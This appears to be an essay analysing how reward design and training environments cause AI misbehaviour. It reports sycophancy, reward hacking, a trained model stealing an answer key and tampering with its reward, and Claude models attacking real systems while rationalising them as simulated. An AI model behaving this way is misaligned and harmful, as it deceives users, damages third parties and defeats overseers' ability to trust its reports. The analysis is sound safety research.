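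Two additions to a reward can each leave the best policy unchanged but change it when combined. In a made-up example, suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and each addition scores the flattering answer 0.25 higher. With either addition alone, the frank answer still scores 0.15 higher overall. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.10 higher, so the best policy changes.

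You don't need to know the order of the updates to explain the flattery. The combined reward began to favour it, and training moved the model towards it. The flattery also appeared in ordinary conversations, where the ratings came from, whereas the goblins appeared in conversations that their reward never scored. The learning-trajectory view also predicts the flattery, so this case doesn't count against that view.

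OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because they included the same thumbs ratings as the reward. On these measures, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and it launched the update even though some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. Withdrawing the update restored the old behaviour but didn't reveal which change had contributed most to the problem, and OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment.

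### Anthropic's search for a cause in training

In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that faulty environments in its own training contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour, though it didn't think they were the only cause. An environment is a task and the program that scores it, and it is faulty if a model can cheat it or can't pass it honestly.

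During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, engineers noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that had never mentioned one. Anthropic traced the habit to environments whose prompts included a reviewer. The model had also learned to add excessive disclaimers, which exploited a reward for honesty. Anthropic fixed the environments and went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier, which had neither habit. If only the optimal policy mattered, fixing the environments and training for long enough would also have removed the habits. Going back may simply have required less training, but it also avoided relying on later training to remove them.

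Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments that they knew it could cheat, something Anthropic tries to avoid. In simulations, the trained model attacked other organisations' computers to steal an answer key and tampered with its own reward. The copy they started from never made unauthorised attacks. The trained model still appeared aligned where there was no clear grader and no misconduct that would earn a high reward. It comes close to the reward optimizer that Turner predicted ordinary reinforcement learning wouldn't produce, although the researchers had selected its environments for their flaws. Comparing the model before and after training also can't separate the effect of those flaws from that of a large amount of further training.

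In September, Anthropic published an investigation of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public site while repeatedly describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic called this *biased reasoning* because the model explained away evidence that its targets were real.

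Anthropic looked for the cause in training and found no single one. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% late in training, so reinforcement learning didn't seem to be rewarding such reasoning consistently. In simulated tests scored from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. Anthropic hypothesizes that the newer models did better because it had improved the ordinary training environments and added *alignment environments*. In one kind, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns reward only by accepting failure.

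Anthropic has something close to a control run for the second part of this hypothesis. It took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning, when its average score was about 5.2, and trained it with more alignment environments. The copy's score fell to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had also trained an earlier version of Mythos 5 with a few such environments, but released a version without them, partly because employees found the released version more usable. That version also had a new penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the environments.

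The hypothesis partly fits the optimal-policy view, because removing loopholes and rewarding a model for stopping both change which behaviour earns the most reward. It is not a test of whether two rewards with the same optimum produce different models. But the improvement appeared in simulated attacks that Anthropic hadn't specifically trained against, since it wasn't closely tracking biased reasoning at the time. Explaining this requires knowing how a lesson about impossible tasks carries over to other situations, and the optimal policy in training doesn't show that.

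Another result from Anthropic fits the defender's reply about varying the cues in training. Most safety training for its Claude 4 models had used chat without tools. The company kept the users' requests the same but added descriptions of irrelevant tools and made the system prompts more varied. Misconduct fell substantially in tasks where the model used tools.

### What outsiders can check

According to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026), Wired reported that OpenAI's latest model had an instruction never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. OpenAI published its explanation the next day. Outsiders could see the model's mentions of goblins, but only OpenAI had the reward scores and training records on which that explanation depends.

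A developer can also change its interpretation of its own records. In July 2026, Anthropic described its security incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude had apparently believed that its targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that claim, saying it had relied too heavily on what the model wrote about its beliefs. It has since given METR, an independent evaluator, access to transcripts and employees for a separate investigation.

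Post-mortems would be a biased sample even if they were all accurate, because companies write them about behaviour that spread far enough for somebody to notice. If a reward creates a habit that stays within one personality, usually nobody investigates it, so we can't tell from post-mortems how often habits spread.
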